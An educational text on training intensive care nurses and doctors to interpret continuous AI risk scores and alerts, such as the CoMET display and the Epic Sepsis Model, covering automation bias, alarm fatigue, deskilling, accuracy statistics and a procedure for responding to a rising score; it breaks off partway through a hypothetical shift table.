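# Training intensive care clinicians to use continuous AI predictions without over-relying on them or losing skill

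## What continuous predictions in intensive care are, and how their use goes wrong

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose heart, lungs or other organs are failing or may soon fail. These patients can worsen within minutes, so staff continuously monitor their heart rhythm, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, breathing rate and temperature. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit. Some units now also run software that combines these measurements with laboratory results and charted data to repeatedly estimate, day and night, what may happen to the patient over the next hours. Nurses and doctors who use this software need to know what its outputs mean, when to act on them and when to set them aside, and they need to remain able to judge a patient without them.

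### From the bedside to the screen

Bienefeld, in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (2025), observed 30 morning shifts in six ICUs of about 10 to 14 beds. Each shift had 8 to 12 nurses and 6 to 8 physicians. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) oversaw up to five patients, and attending physicians were responsible for the whole unit. Shifts lasted 8.5 hours, so three teams worked each day. According to *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, one nurse often looks after several patients whose alarms sound at the same time and has to decide whom to go to first. Nurses also receive most of the signals from predictive systems (Limongi, *Deciding with the machine*, 2026), so the doctor who decides on treatment will often hear about an output second-hand.

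Electrodes, a clip on a finger or foot and a catheter in an artery send signals to the monitor, which turns them into numbers such as heart rate. The laboratory posts its results in another system. Ventilators transmit some settings automatically and staff type in others, as *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes for a large German university hospital. Prediction software collects all this data, computes further quantities from it, such as how much the heart rate varies, and passes the result to a statistical model. Developers have fitted the model to records of past patients that show who went on to have the predicted event. The model estimates the current patient's risk of that event within a set period, such as the next 12 hours, called the *prediction horizon*.

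Doctors have long used risk scores. For example, they calculate the Pediatric Index of Mortality from data collected in a child's first hours in the unit. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* criticizes such scores for not accounting for how the child's condition changes afterwards. A score that software keeps recalculating does account for these changes, which makes it attractive but also causes much of the difficulty in using it.

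### What the software leaves to the clinician

Software can deliver its result in four forms.

| Output | What the software does | What remains for the nurse or doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed risk score | Shows a number, colour or graph and keeps it up to date | Look at it, notice a change, find the cause, decide whether to act |
| Interruptive alert | Sounds or opens a message when the risk crosses a threshold | Judge whether the alert is true, find the cause, decide whether to act |
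| Treatment suggestion | Proposes an action, such as a higher dose of a drug that raises blood pressure | Check the proposal against the patient, then accept, change or reject it |
| Closed-loop control | Adjusts the drug pump or the ventilator directly | Set the target, supervise, take over when the control fails |

*Streaming output* means scores, alerts and suggestions that software recalculates as new patient data arrive. An alert saves the clinician from having to notice a problem, and a suggestion gives them a proposed decision to start from. The term excludes closed-loop control, in which the software adjusts treatment before anyone has considered the change. Supervising such a system is a different job from judging advice and needs different training.

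How tiresome alerts become depends largely on their *positive predictive value*, the share that are followed by the predicted event. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes a hypothetical 20-bed ICU where software scores every patient six times a day, 5% of the 120 scorings trigger an alert, and the positive predictive value is 20%. Staff get six alerts a day, and about five of them are false. Positive predictive value also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the software predicts. With a 12-hour horizon, an alert 14 hours before the event counts as false, although few nurses would call it useless.

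### The CoMET display

CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) is a commercial display. The University of Virginia finished introducing it in July 2022 in its 24-bed paediatric ICU, which treats children with heart disease and other medical or surgical conditions. Spaeder, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in some detail in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*.

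Every 15 minutes, the software calculates each child's risk of "cardiovascular instability" and risk of "respiratory instability" over the next 12 hours. It uses three electrocardiogram leads sampled 240 times a second, pulse and arterial pressure waveforms sampled 120 times a second, vital signs taken every two seconds, eleven laboratory values and the child's age. Each calculation uses the previous 30 minutes of vital signs (Miller, Kausch and Spaeder, 2025, *Predictive analytics characterize cardiovascular function and outcomes following cardiac surgery*).

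Spaeder and colleagues list no drug doses or nursing observations among the score's inputs. If a nurse has just doubled an infusion or sees that a child is tiring, the score can reflect this only indirectly and after a delay. What the nurse knows may also be more valuable than the score's inputs. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, a trial protocol from outside intensive care, notes that nurses' worry often precedes any obvious change in vital signs.

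The names of the two risks are broader than the events used to train their models. Both models are random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. The developers trained the cardiovascular model on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the respiratory model on emergency intubation, the unplanned placing of a breathing tube. They did not train either model on cardiac arrests.

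Each child appears on the screen as a comet. Its horizontal position shows the cardiovascular score, and its vertical position shows the respiratory score. The head carries the bed number, and the tail traces the scores over the last three hours, so a long tail means they have changed rapidly. Each score is a multiple of the unit's average risk, so 1 is average and 4 is four times the average. Converting a score to a probability requires knowing that average. If it were, for example, a hypothetical 1% chance of the event in the next 12 hours, a score of 4 would correspond to a 4% chance.

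Next to the chart the software ranks the children by a composite score, the square root of the sum of the two squared scores:

composite = √(cardiovascular² + respiratory²)

A child with scores of 3 and 2 gets a ranking value of about 3.6. A child at average risk on both scores gets 1.4, so staff who have learned that "1 is average" cannot apply that rule to the ranking.

Each 12-bed half of the unit has a large screen at its main workstation, and staff can open the display on any computer, including those at the bedside. Under a written rule, they must call a doctor or an advanced practice provider (a nurse practitioner, for instance) to examine any child whose score has risen by 2 within three hours or is above 4. The rule makes the displayed score almost an alert, but Spaeder and colleagues mention no sound or pop-up message, so the rule works only if somebody looks at the screen.

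### How use goes wrong

The errors themselves are easiest to observe. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice or a false alert, and an *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Suppose the tubing of a child's arterial catheter kinks, the recorded blood pressure falls, and the cardiovascular score climbs above 4. A doctor who orders fluid for low blood pressure without first checking the output by examining the child makes a commission error. In the next bed, a child is breathing increasingly hard while the respiratory score stays at 1.3. A newly qualified nurse who puts off calling anyone because the system has flagged nothing makes an omission error, and Limongi describes much the same scene. If the nurse instead missed this child's deterioration while resuscitating a third child, it would not be an omission error in this sense, because the software played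 no part. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment outside intensive care in which the same participants made both errors, overlooking prescribing mistakes when no alert appeared and acting on false alerts.

Such errors come from two habits that people often treat as one. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* means giving automated advice too much weight against other evidence. Suppose an infant has had a respiratory score of 1 since the evening after abdominal surgery. One nurse should examine the infant's breathing every hour but does so only once in four hours because the comet has not moved. This is complacency, even if the infant stays well. Another nurse examines on time and sees the skin between the ribs drawing in with each breath, but discounts this evidence and concludes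 from the score that the infant must be fine. This is automation bias.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, define automation bias as deferring to a system instead of investigating for oneself, which includes some of what the definitions above call complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Course leaders can avoid most of this dispute by recording separately whether the clinician looked and how the clinician interpreted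 what they saw.

A second disagreement matters more in practice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses the term "complacency" only when poor monitoring leads to a failure of performance. But with a fairly reliable system, a nurse may skip checks for months before one of them would have mattered. It seems better to count checks against a standard, which the unit would have to write down.

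The word "calibration" can also confuse, because it applies to both models and people. *Model calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of patients given a 10% risk, about 10% have the event. An older version of the Pediatric Index of Mortality now predicts more deaths than occur, so its calibration has drifted. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the case at hand. Imagine two children with a cardiovascular score of 3, a toddler with a suspected infection and a newborn just back from heart surgery. The model was trained on sepsis cases. Miller and colleagues found no association between this score and outcomes after heart surgery, and suspect that age, white cell count and temperature vary too little among these patients to help the model much. A nurse with calibrated trust gives the toddler's score more weight. Even if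 the model were perfectly calibrated across the whole unit, a nurse who treated both scores the same would trust the newborn's too much. Staff can also use a poorly calibrated model sensibly if they know, for example, that its scores are twice as high as they should be.

Poorly calibrated trust leads to *over-reliance*, following the system when it is wrong, or *under-reliance*, rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms misuse and disuse for automation in general. Under-reliance can also develop from *alarm fatigue*, which means slower or absent responses to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Limongi describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and found stable. After weeks of such alerts, she dismisses them by reflex. If one is correct, she under-relies on the system. A colleague who examines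 the patient and rejects the same alert for a considered but mistaken reason also under-relies on it. Fewer false alerts would help the nurse but do little for the colleague, who needs to learn what the alert picks up.

Other harm builds up over years. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of unaided practice. *Never-skilling* is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work from the start. Suppose the display is down one night and two nurses have to decide which of their patients to see first. One has 15 years of experience and used to do this well, but for several years she has started her rounds at the top of the ranked list. The other qualified after the display arrived and has never ranked patients without it. They may choose equally badly, but the experienced nurse needs practice to recover the skill, while her colleague needs to be taught it from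 the beginning. A unit can't distinguish the two problems from a single test with the display off, so it has to measure unaided skill before the software arrives.

The terminology is not yet settled. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for something close to never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) and *AI In Dental Education* add "mis-skilling", in which clinicians absorb the system's mistakes into their own reasoning.

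### What makes a stream different from a single piece of advice

A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray does so once, and the radiologist agrees or disagrees. CoMET produces 96 values a day for each of its two scores for each patient, or 2,304 values a day when all 12 beds in one half of the unit are full. Staff can't consider every value, so they check only some of them and have to decide when to look before they can decide whether to believe what they see.

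The values also change. A score of 4.2 at 2 a.m. may be 3.1 half an hour later, so a clinician can always wait for the next value. Waiting is sometimes right, but it is also an easy way to put off a decision. Advice that was sound at midnight may no longer apply by 1 a.m., and often there is no single moment when a clinician has clearly followed or rejected the system.

A stream of predictions gives staff no reason to act for most of a shift. Spaeder and colleagues report that one or both scores exceeded 4 for 4.7% of the time, which they convert to 21 instances a day. That figure is consistent with counting hourly averages for the roughly 19 children in the unit on a typical day, so a child who stayed above 4 for five hours probably contributed five instances. There would then be considerably fewer than 21 separate deteriorations a day. Omission errors and complacency both develop when a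 display flags nothing most of the time.

Finally, alerts from continuous predictions compete with other alarms for staff attention. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult ICUs generate roughly 820 alarms per patient per day. At that rate, a nurse with one patient hears about 290 in an 8.5-hour shift. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that fewer than 23% of ICU alarms are actionable. In their own work, they call an alarm actionable only if staff must respond with an intervention, and examining the patient does not count. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* reports that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. The share depends on the definition, but by all of these estimates most alarms need no treatment. Even a good prediction alert therefore reaches staff who have learned that most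 alarms can wait.

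## Reading a risk score, an alert and the absence of an alert

Before a nurse can make much use of a 4 beside a bed number, she needs to know which event the score predicts, over what period, whether the number is a risk or a multiple of an average risk, which data went into it, how old those data are, and which patients it has been tested on. The event and the period come first because nobody can judge the size of a risk without them. A unit can print most of this information on a card next to the screen, so only the age of the data needs checking at the bedside each time.

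### What the number refers to

Clinicians can't rely on a score's name to know which event it predicts. CoMET's "cardiovascular instability" score comes from a model of sepsis, and even "sepsis" has several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the electronic health record sold by the US company Epic Systems, on 198,494 encounters in a US hospital group. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters by the definition common in research, but in 1.2% by the definition behind US hospital quality reporting. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the research definition includes only patients for whom doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics,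 so a septic patient whom nobody treated counts as not having sepsis.

The period on which a model is scored can completely change what its accuracy figure means. Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, report values of 0.955 to 0.986 for a model that predicts death in the ICU, after retraining it on local patients. But they scored it on the last 48 hours of each stay, when many of the patients who died were probably already visibly dying. They warn that the figures do not support using the model for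 early warning.

A CoMET score is a multiple of the unit's average risk, so a score of 4 means an absolute risk of 4% if that average is 1%, 0.8% if it is 0.2%, and 20% if it is 5%. Staff should learn the unit's average along with the score, because "four times the risk" and "a 4% risk" can describe the same child but leave quite different impressions. A score of 1 means average risk among children who are ill enough to need intensive care, not that the child is well.

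Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a doctor who moves from one to the other has to relearn the scale.

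A recently calculated score can rely on old data. Spaeder and colleagues describe CoMET's cuff blood pressure as "sample-and-hold", meaning the software keeps using the last reading until the next one arrives. If the cuff inflates once an hour, a new score may use a pressure that is almost an hour old. Pardo and colleagues carry creatinine, platelets, bilirubin and the coma score forward from hour to hour in the same way, and fill gaps in a patient's first hour with the median of other patients. Dutta and colleagues replaced missing oxygen records with "room air", so if nobody has charted a patient's oxygen mask, the calculation treats the patient as breathing without supplemental oxygen.

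Finally, the patients in the test may have been easier to tell apart by risk than those in the unit. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 per encounter, but 68% of their patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from that department. When they tested how well each individual score predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

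### One thousand patient-shifts

Suppose a unit follows 1,000 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), and the predicted event occurs in 30 of them. The software has a *sensitivity* of 80%, so it gives an alert in 80% of the patient-shifts with an event. Its *specificity* is 90%, so it gives no alert in 90% of the patient-shifts without an event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
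| Alert | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alert | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 121 alerts, 24 are true, a positive predictive value of about 20%. The 97 false alerts come from only 10% of the patient-shifts without an event, but there are so many of these shifts that false alerts outnumber true ones by four to one. A fairly good model produces this ratio when the event is rare, so it doesn't mean that the software is broken.

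An event occurs in 6 (0.7%) of the 879 patient-shifts without an alert. The absence of an alert is therefore correct more than 99% of the time, but predicting "no event" for every patient would be correct 97% of the time. The 6 missed events are one in five of all events. A full 20-bed unit with three shifts a day accumulates 1,000 patient-shifts in about 17 days. Its staff would see seven alerts a day, one or two of them true, and a patient without an alert would have the event about every three days.

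These percentages belong to the unit as much as to the software. If 100 of the 1,000 patient-shifts had an event, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true and 90 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 47%. With only 10 events it would be about 7%. A hospital that quotes another hospital's positive predictive value to its staff may therefore mislead them badly. (Changing the alert threshold would move the numbers too, by trading misses against false alerts.)

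### From the average patient to the one in the bed

The 20% applies to a patient about whom the clinician knows nothing except that there was an alert. Clinicians nearly always know more. Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and thinks the risk is about 30%. To combine this judgement with the alert, she can use a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often an output appears in patients who have the event and in those who do not:

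alert: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8

silence: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.20 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.22

The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. A 30% risk means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. After an alert, the odds are 0.43 × 8 = 3.43, and dividing 3.43 by 4.43 gives a probability of about 77%. Without an alert, the odds are 0.43 × 0.22 = 0.095, a probability of about 9%. Starting from the average risk of 3%, the same calculation gives the table's 20% after an alert and 0.7% without one.

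So without an alert, this patient's risk is still 9%, three times the average patient's risk before any output, and a doctor who was worried should remain so. This conclusion holds even though nobody estimates risk at the bedside to the nearest percent. If the initial estimate were 20% or 40%, the risk without an alert would be about 5% or 13%. The common mistake is to apply the 0.7% from the table to a patient who already looked ill.

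### The Epic Sepsis Model

Real products may have much weaker likelihood ratios than this example. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The study covered hospital inpatients generally, not intensive care in particular. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

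Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model gave alerts in 6,971 (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.63. By these counts, an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.9, and the absence of an alert multiplied them by 0.8. For the patient with a 30% risk, an alert would raise the risk to only 45%, and the absence of an alert would lower it to only 26%.

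Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently and that Epic's reliance on billing codes was imprecise. He did not call the company's analysis wrong. This difference over which event the score predicts affected the reputation of a product used at hundreds of hospitals.

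Version 2 followed in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. At Michigan, the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of septic patients, and specificity was 83%. Specificity in the 2021 study also works out at 83%, but sensitivity was only 33%. The two studies define sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement seems real. For the patient with a 30% chance of sepsis beforehand, an alert would now raise that chance to about 60%, and no alert would lower it to about 17%.

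Yet the positive predictive value at Michigan rose only from 12% to 13%, because sepsis was rarer among the patients in the newer study. Staff who judge the software by the share of alerts that turn out to be true may not notice that it has become much better. It also matters which version they have, since in August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organizations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

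### When the clinician and the model use the same data

The update from 30% to 77% is correct only if the alert is new evidence, and often much of it isn't. Suppose the doctor arrived at 30% because the patient's heart rate is high, the blood pressure is falling and the lactate (an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) has doubled. If the model uses the same three measurements, its alert largely repeats what she has already considered, and multiplying the odds by 8 counts that evidence twice.

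The same problem affects specificity. The 90% figure is an average over all patients, most of whom are plainly stable and rarely set off an alert. Among patients whose risk a doctor puts at 30%, even those who turn out fine have a fast heart rate and low blood pressure, and many of them will set off alerts. Suppose that in this group the software gives an alert for 85% of patients who have the event and 60% of those who do not. An alert then raises the risk from 30% to only 38%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 14% instead of 9%. If the alert depended only on information the doctor had already weighed correctly, neither result should change her estimate.

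In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analyzed version 1's scores from 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, varying which scores they counted. With every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. When they also removed scores from after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. With those scores removed, 5% of the patients with alerts developed sepsis, the same rate as among all patients. Earlier scores were also based on fewer test results, which may explain part of the fall. Still, many of the correct alerts were evidently for patients staff were already treating.

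Version 2 does better. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first such order. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under the research definition when they stopped counting scores at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test. Even these studies probably overstate how much an alert adds to what staff already know, because a nurse may have been worried for an hour before anyone ordered a test.

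How far a clinician should update therefore depends on where her own estimate came from. If she is worried because the skin is mottled or the patient's wife says he isn't himself, and the model doesn't have that information, an update closer to the full one is reasonable. The same is true if the alert reflects a laboratory result she hasn't seen yet. If she has just read the same numbers off the monitor, the alert should change her estimate very little.

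### Repeated alerts, and three ways of counting them

It would be the same mistake to apply the full likelihood ratio of 8 again when a second alert comes 15 minutes after the first. That would raise the patient's probability from 77% to 96%, and a third alert would raise it above 99%. The full ratio applies again only if the new alert is independent of the old one, and successive alerts on one patient are not. Each CoMET calculation uses the last 30 minutes of vital signs, so two calculations 15 minutes apart share half of that period, and the laboratory values may not have changed since the morning. A kinked arterial catheter that causes one false alert can cause the next four as well. Several alerts in an hour may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A later alert adds more when it uses new information, such as a fresh blood test or a pressure measured by another method.

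When alerts repeat, their accuracy also depends on whether people count alerts or patients. Suppose in the 1,000 patient-shifts each true alert sounds three times before staff act on it, while each false one sounds eight times because the patient's heart rate stays high all shift. Then 72 of 848 alerts are true, about 8%, although 20% of the flagged patient-shifts still have an event. A manager who counts patients and a nurse who counts alerts will therefore report different but correct accuracy figures for the same software.

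A third way is to count every recalculated score, whether or not a message appears. The 2026 results of Wong and colleagues show how far the figures move, using the same threshold throughout at each of the four health systems:

| What the researchers counted | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital encounter once | 13–26% | 60% |
| Each score, sepsis later in the stay | 13–26% | 19–31% |
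| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 3–5% | 22–42% |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2–4% | 25–44% |

Patients at Michigan had a median of 93 scores each. An evaluation that counts per encounter records a success if any score before sepsis was high, no matter how many were low, whereas one that counts per score records a miss for each low score in the hours before sepsis.

In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual count per patient is also biased. They ran version 2 without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted per patient and 0.62 when counted per prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24. For patients with sepsis, the count per patient used the highest score in the eight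 hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of them left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert. Counting per patient can instead make a model look worse in a unit where patients without the event stay longer and have more chances of a high score.

Which count to use depends on the purpose. A charge nurse choosing patients for a watch list needs the figure per patient, while a bedside nurse judging how seriously to take an alert needs the figure per alert, with the prediction horizon stated. An accuracy figure in a vendor's leaflet is of little use to either nurse if the leaflet doesn't state whether it is per patient or per alert.

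### Tests in intensive care

Most of these patients were not in intensive care. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a test on patients who were. The model had been trained on ICU patients in Boston to predict every hour whether sepsis would begin within six hours. The researchers applied it unchanged to records of 40,132 stays in eight ICUs at the Charité hospital in Berlin, from 2012 to 2021. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of the stays. Across all hourly scores, the AUROC was 0.84 for Boston patients not used in training and 0.67 for the Berlin patients.

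With the threshold set for a sensitivity of 80%, the model would have raised 0.74 alarms per hour for each Berlin patient who developed sepsis and 0.55 for each who did not. A patient without sepsis would therefore set off between four and five alarms in an 8.5-hour shift. Muting further alarms for four hours after each one would cut this to about one, but the two groups would remain hard to tell apart by alarm rate, at 0.18 per hour with sepsis and 0.14 without.

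This result calls for some caution because no clinician saw the scores, the model was a research model rather than a product, and the Berlin records lacked culture results. The researchers instead inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and this change of definition may explain some of the fall in accuracy. But lower accuracy in intensive care agrees with the 0.76 that Dutta and colleagues found there. It is also unsurprising, because half of the Berlin patients without sepsis received antibiotics and 38% received drugs to raise their blood pressure, so they already resembled septic patients.

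It is hard to predict how much worse a model will perform in a new unit. Pardo and colleagues applied their mortality model, also from Boston, unchanged to three other collections of ICU records. Its AUROC was 0.868 in Bern and 0.834 across many US hospitals, but 0.489 in Amsterdam, which is no better than chance. After retraining on local patients, it did well on all three. So a unit that buys a model should ask for results from its own patients before it teaches staff any performance figures.

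### What silence can mean

The software may give no alert because the risk is low, because the score is just below the threshold, or because the patient is at risk of an event that the model doesn't predict. A low CoMET score, for example, is weak evidence against a sudden bleed.

Version 2 of the Epic model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and Epic recommends discarding them. At Michigan, 30% of the septic encounters met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so clinicians could infer nothing from the absence of an alert in those patients.

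An earlier alert may also have muted a later one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later become septic often set off a false alert early on, and the muting that follows suppresses a correctly timed alert. A nurse who takes over a patient with no current alerts therefore needs to know whether anyone has muted them.

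Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, without regard to how often the system misses cases. Their paper is conceptual and tests nothing. The definition seems slightly too broad, because the absence of an alert is evidence of safety. In the 1,000 patient-shifts, the average patient's risk falls from 3% to 0.7% when there is no alert, so a nurse is right to feel somewhat reassured. She would be mistaken to feel equally reassured about a patient she was already worried about, or about one for whom the software had no current data.

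Karraz and Shahin also point out that when staff follow a wrong alert, the record contains the alert, but when they overlook a patient because there was no alert, the record shows an ordinary late diagnosis with no link to the software. Incident reports will therefore tend to miss events like the 6 among the 879 patient-shifts without an alert, and a unit that wants to know how many it has missed must search for them.

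## Following a score over time and deciding what to do

Most changes in a score during a shift need no response, and a nurse who examined the patient after every one would have little time for other work. A few need a quick response. Spaeder and colleagues describe a four-month-old infant whose CoMET scores began to rise at about 9 a.m. on the morning after abdominal surgery. Doctors intubated the infant at about 11. The infant's heart then stopped, and they restarted it. Two hours is enough time to examine a child, find a cause and prepare for a risky procedure if staff start when the scores begin to rise.

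### A procedure for a rising score

The six steps below are based on how the software works, not on a trial of the steps. A patient who is blue, unresponsive or bleeding needs treatment before anyone checks the score.

1. Check the signal and the age of the data. Look at the waveforms as well as the numbers, compare the arterial pressure with a fresh cuff reading, and see when the laboratory last posted results.
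2. Examine the patient: effort of breathing, skin colour and warmth, alertness, urine, drains and wounds, and the pumps and tubing too.
3. Look for a cause. The score gives a risk but no diagnosis, so someone has to name the likeliest explanation and the most dangerous one.
4. Decide whether to treat, order a test, call someone or deliberately wait.
5. Set a clock time for the next look, and agree now which finding would change the plan.
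6. Record the score, the findings, the suspected cause, the decision and the time of the next look.

In step 1, how fast the score rose helps staff decide where to look first. A jump within a single recalculation suggests a sensor fault or a newly posted result, while a climb over an hour or two more often reflects a change in the patient's condition. But a collapsed lung or a sudden bleed can also make a score jump, so staff can't determine the cause from speed alone.

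Worrying examination findings are reason enough to call a doctor, whatever the score. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) argue in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of research on general wards, that accepting "worry" as a reason to call for help lets nurses act on their intuition early.

Step 4 allows many responses. The protocol for a ward trial of CoMET, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, lists taking a blood culture, calling the rapid response team (a hospital's emergency team for patients who worsen on a ward), starting oxygen, or only watching closely and reassessing in an hour. Waiting is reasonable if clinicians set a time to reassess the patient.

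The right interval before rechecking a score depends partly on the prediction horizon. An hour may be reasonable for a patient who looks well and has a raised 12-hour risk, but it is too long for a warning about the next five minutes. The interval also depends on what staff have just changed. After they correct a sensor, CoMET needs half an hour of clean vital signs before its score is useful again.

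In the Virginia unit, step 6 could happen when the bedside nurse validates each hour's average score, which is required before the score enters the patient's record. The nurse could add a line of reasoning then, but could also click "accept" without considering the score.

### Artefact, extra tests and successful treatment

An artefact is a measurement that comes from the equipment and not from the patient. For example, the pressure sensor of an arterial catheter has to sit level with the heart. If someone lowers the bed by 20 cm and the sensor stays on its pole, the monitor shows a pressure about 15 mmHg too low, even though the waveform looks normal. A cuff reading reveals the error within a minute. A sensor that hangs too low is more dangerous because it makes the pressure look healthy and keeps the score down, so nobody has a reason to check.

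A score can also rise because clinicians are watching the patient more closely. Some models deliberately use staff behaviour as an input. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), for example, estimates a patient's risk from how registered nurses chart, including extra observations and comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* justifies this approach by noting that nurses document their worries throughout the record, but colleagues rarely read these notes. A doctor who hasn't seen the patient can therefore learn something from a rise in the score, but the nurse whose charting caused it would be counting her own worry twice if she took it as confirmation.

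Models without such inputs can produce a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a patient's white cell count has been rising since dawn, but the software is still using the 5 a.m. result. A worried doctor orders a new count at 11, and the score jumps when the laboratory posts it at 11:30. The timing of the jump reflects when the doctor ordered the test, even though the count had been rising for hours.

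A falling score is hard to interpret when treatment has changed. If a nurse doubles an infusion that raises blood pressure, the pressure recovers and the score may fall, yet the patient now depends on twice the dose. The lower score suggests that the treatment is working, but it is little help in judging how the patient would do without it. More support doesn't always come with a lower score, however. In children after heart surgery, Miller and colleagues found that hourly CoMET scores correlated with the amount of heart and blood pressure drugs the children were receiving, so the sickest children tended to have high scores despite treatment.

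Patients with the same risk score can need different responses. Pulick et al. (2026) found that a sizable share of patients were not yet receiving treatment when their score rose. These patients may need to start treatment, whereas a patient with the same score who has been treated for three hours may need a different treatment. Staff can tell these cases apart only if they read the score together with the drug doses and the oxygen and ventilator settings.

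Successful treatment also distorts the statistics. If a nurse responds to an alert and the doctor treats the cause, preventing the predicted event, a simple count records the alert as false. The software's positive predictive value may therefore fall in a unit that responds well.

### One shift with one child

Suppose a nurse is caring for a three-year-old on the second day after bowel surgery. The unit uses CoMET and the Virginia rule, under which any score above 4 or a rise of 2 within three hours prompts a call. All the values here are hypothetical.

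| Time | Cardiovascular | Respiratory | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Handover; 1 litre of oxygen a minute; last blood tests at 05:00 |
| 08:15 | 4.3 | 1.2 | Arterial pressure down by 15 mmHg; child warm and alert |
| 09:15 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Pressure normal after the nurse moved the sensor |
| 10:45 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 40 breaths a minute, up from 28; nostrils flaring; 2 litres of oxygen |
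| 11:45 | 2.8 | 3.4 | New blood results; X-ray shows partial collapse of the left lung |
| 13:00 | 2.7 | 3.1 | High-flow oxygen since noon, at 50% |
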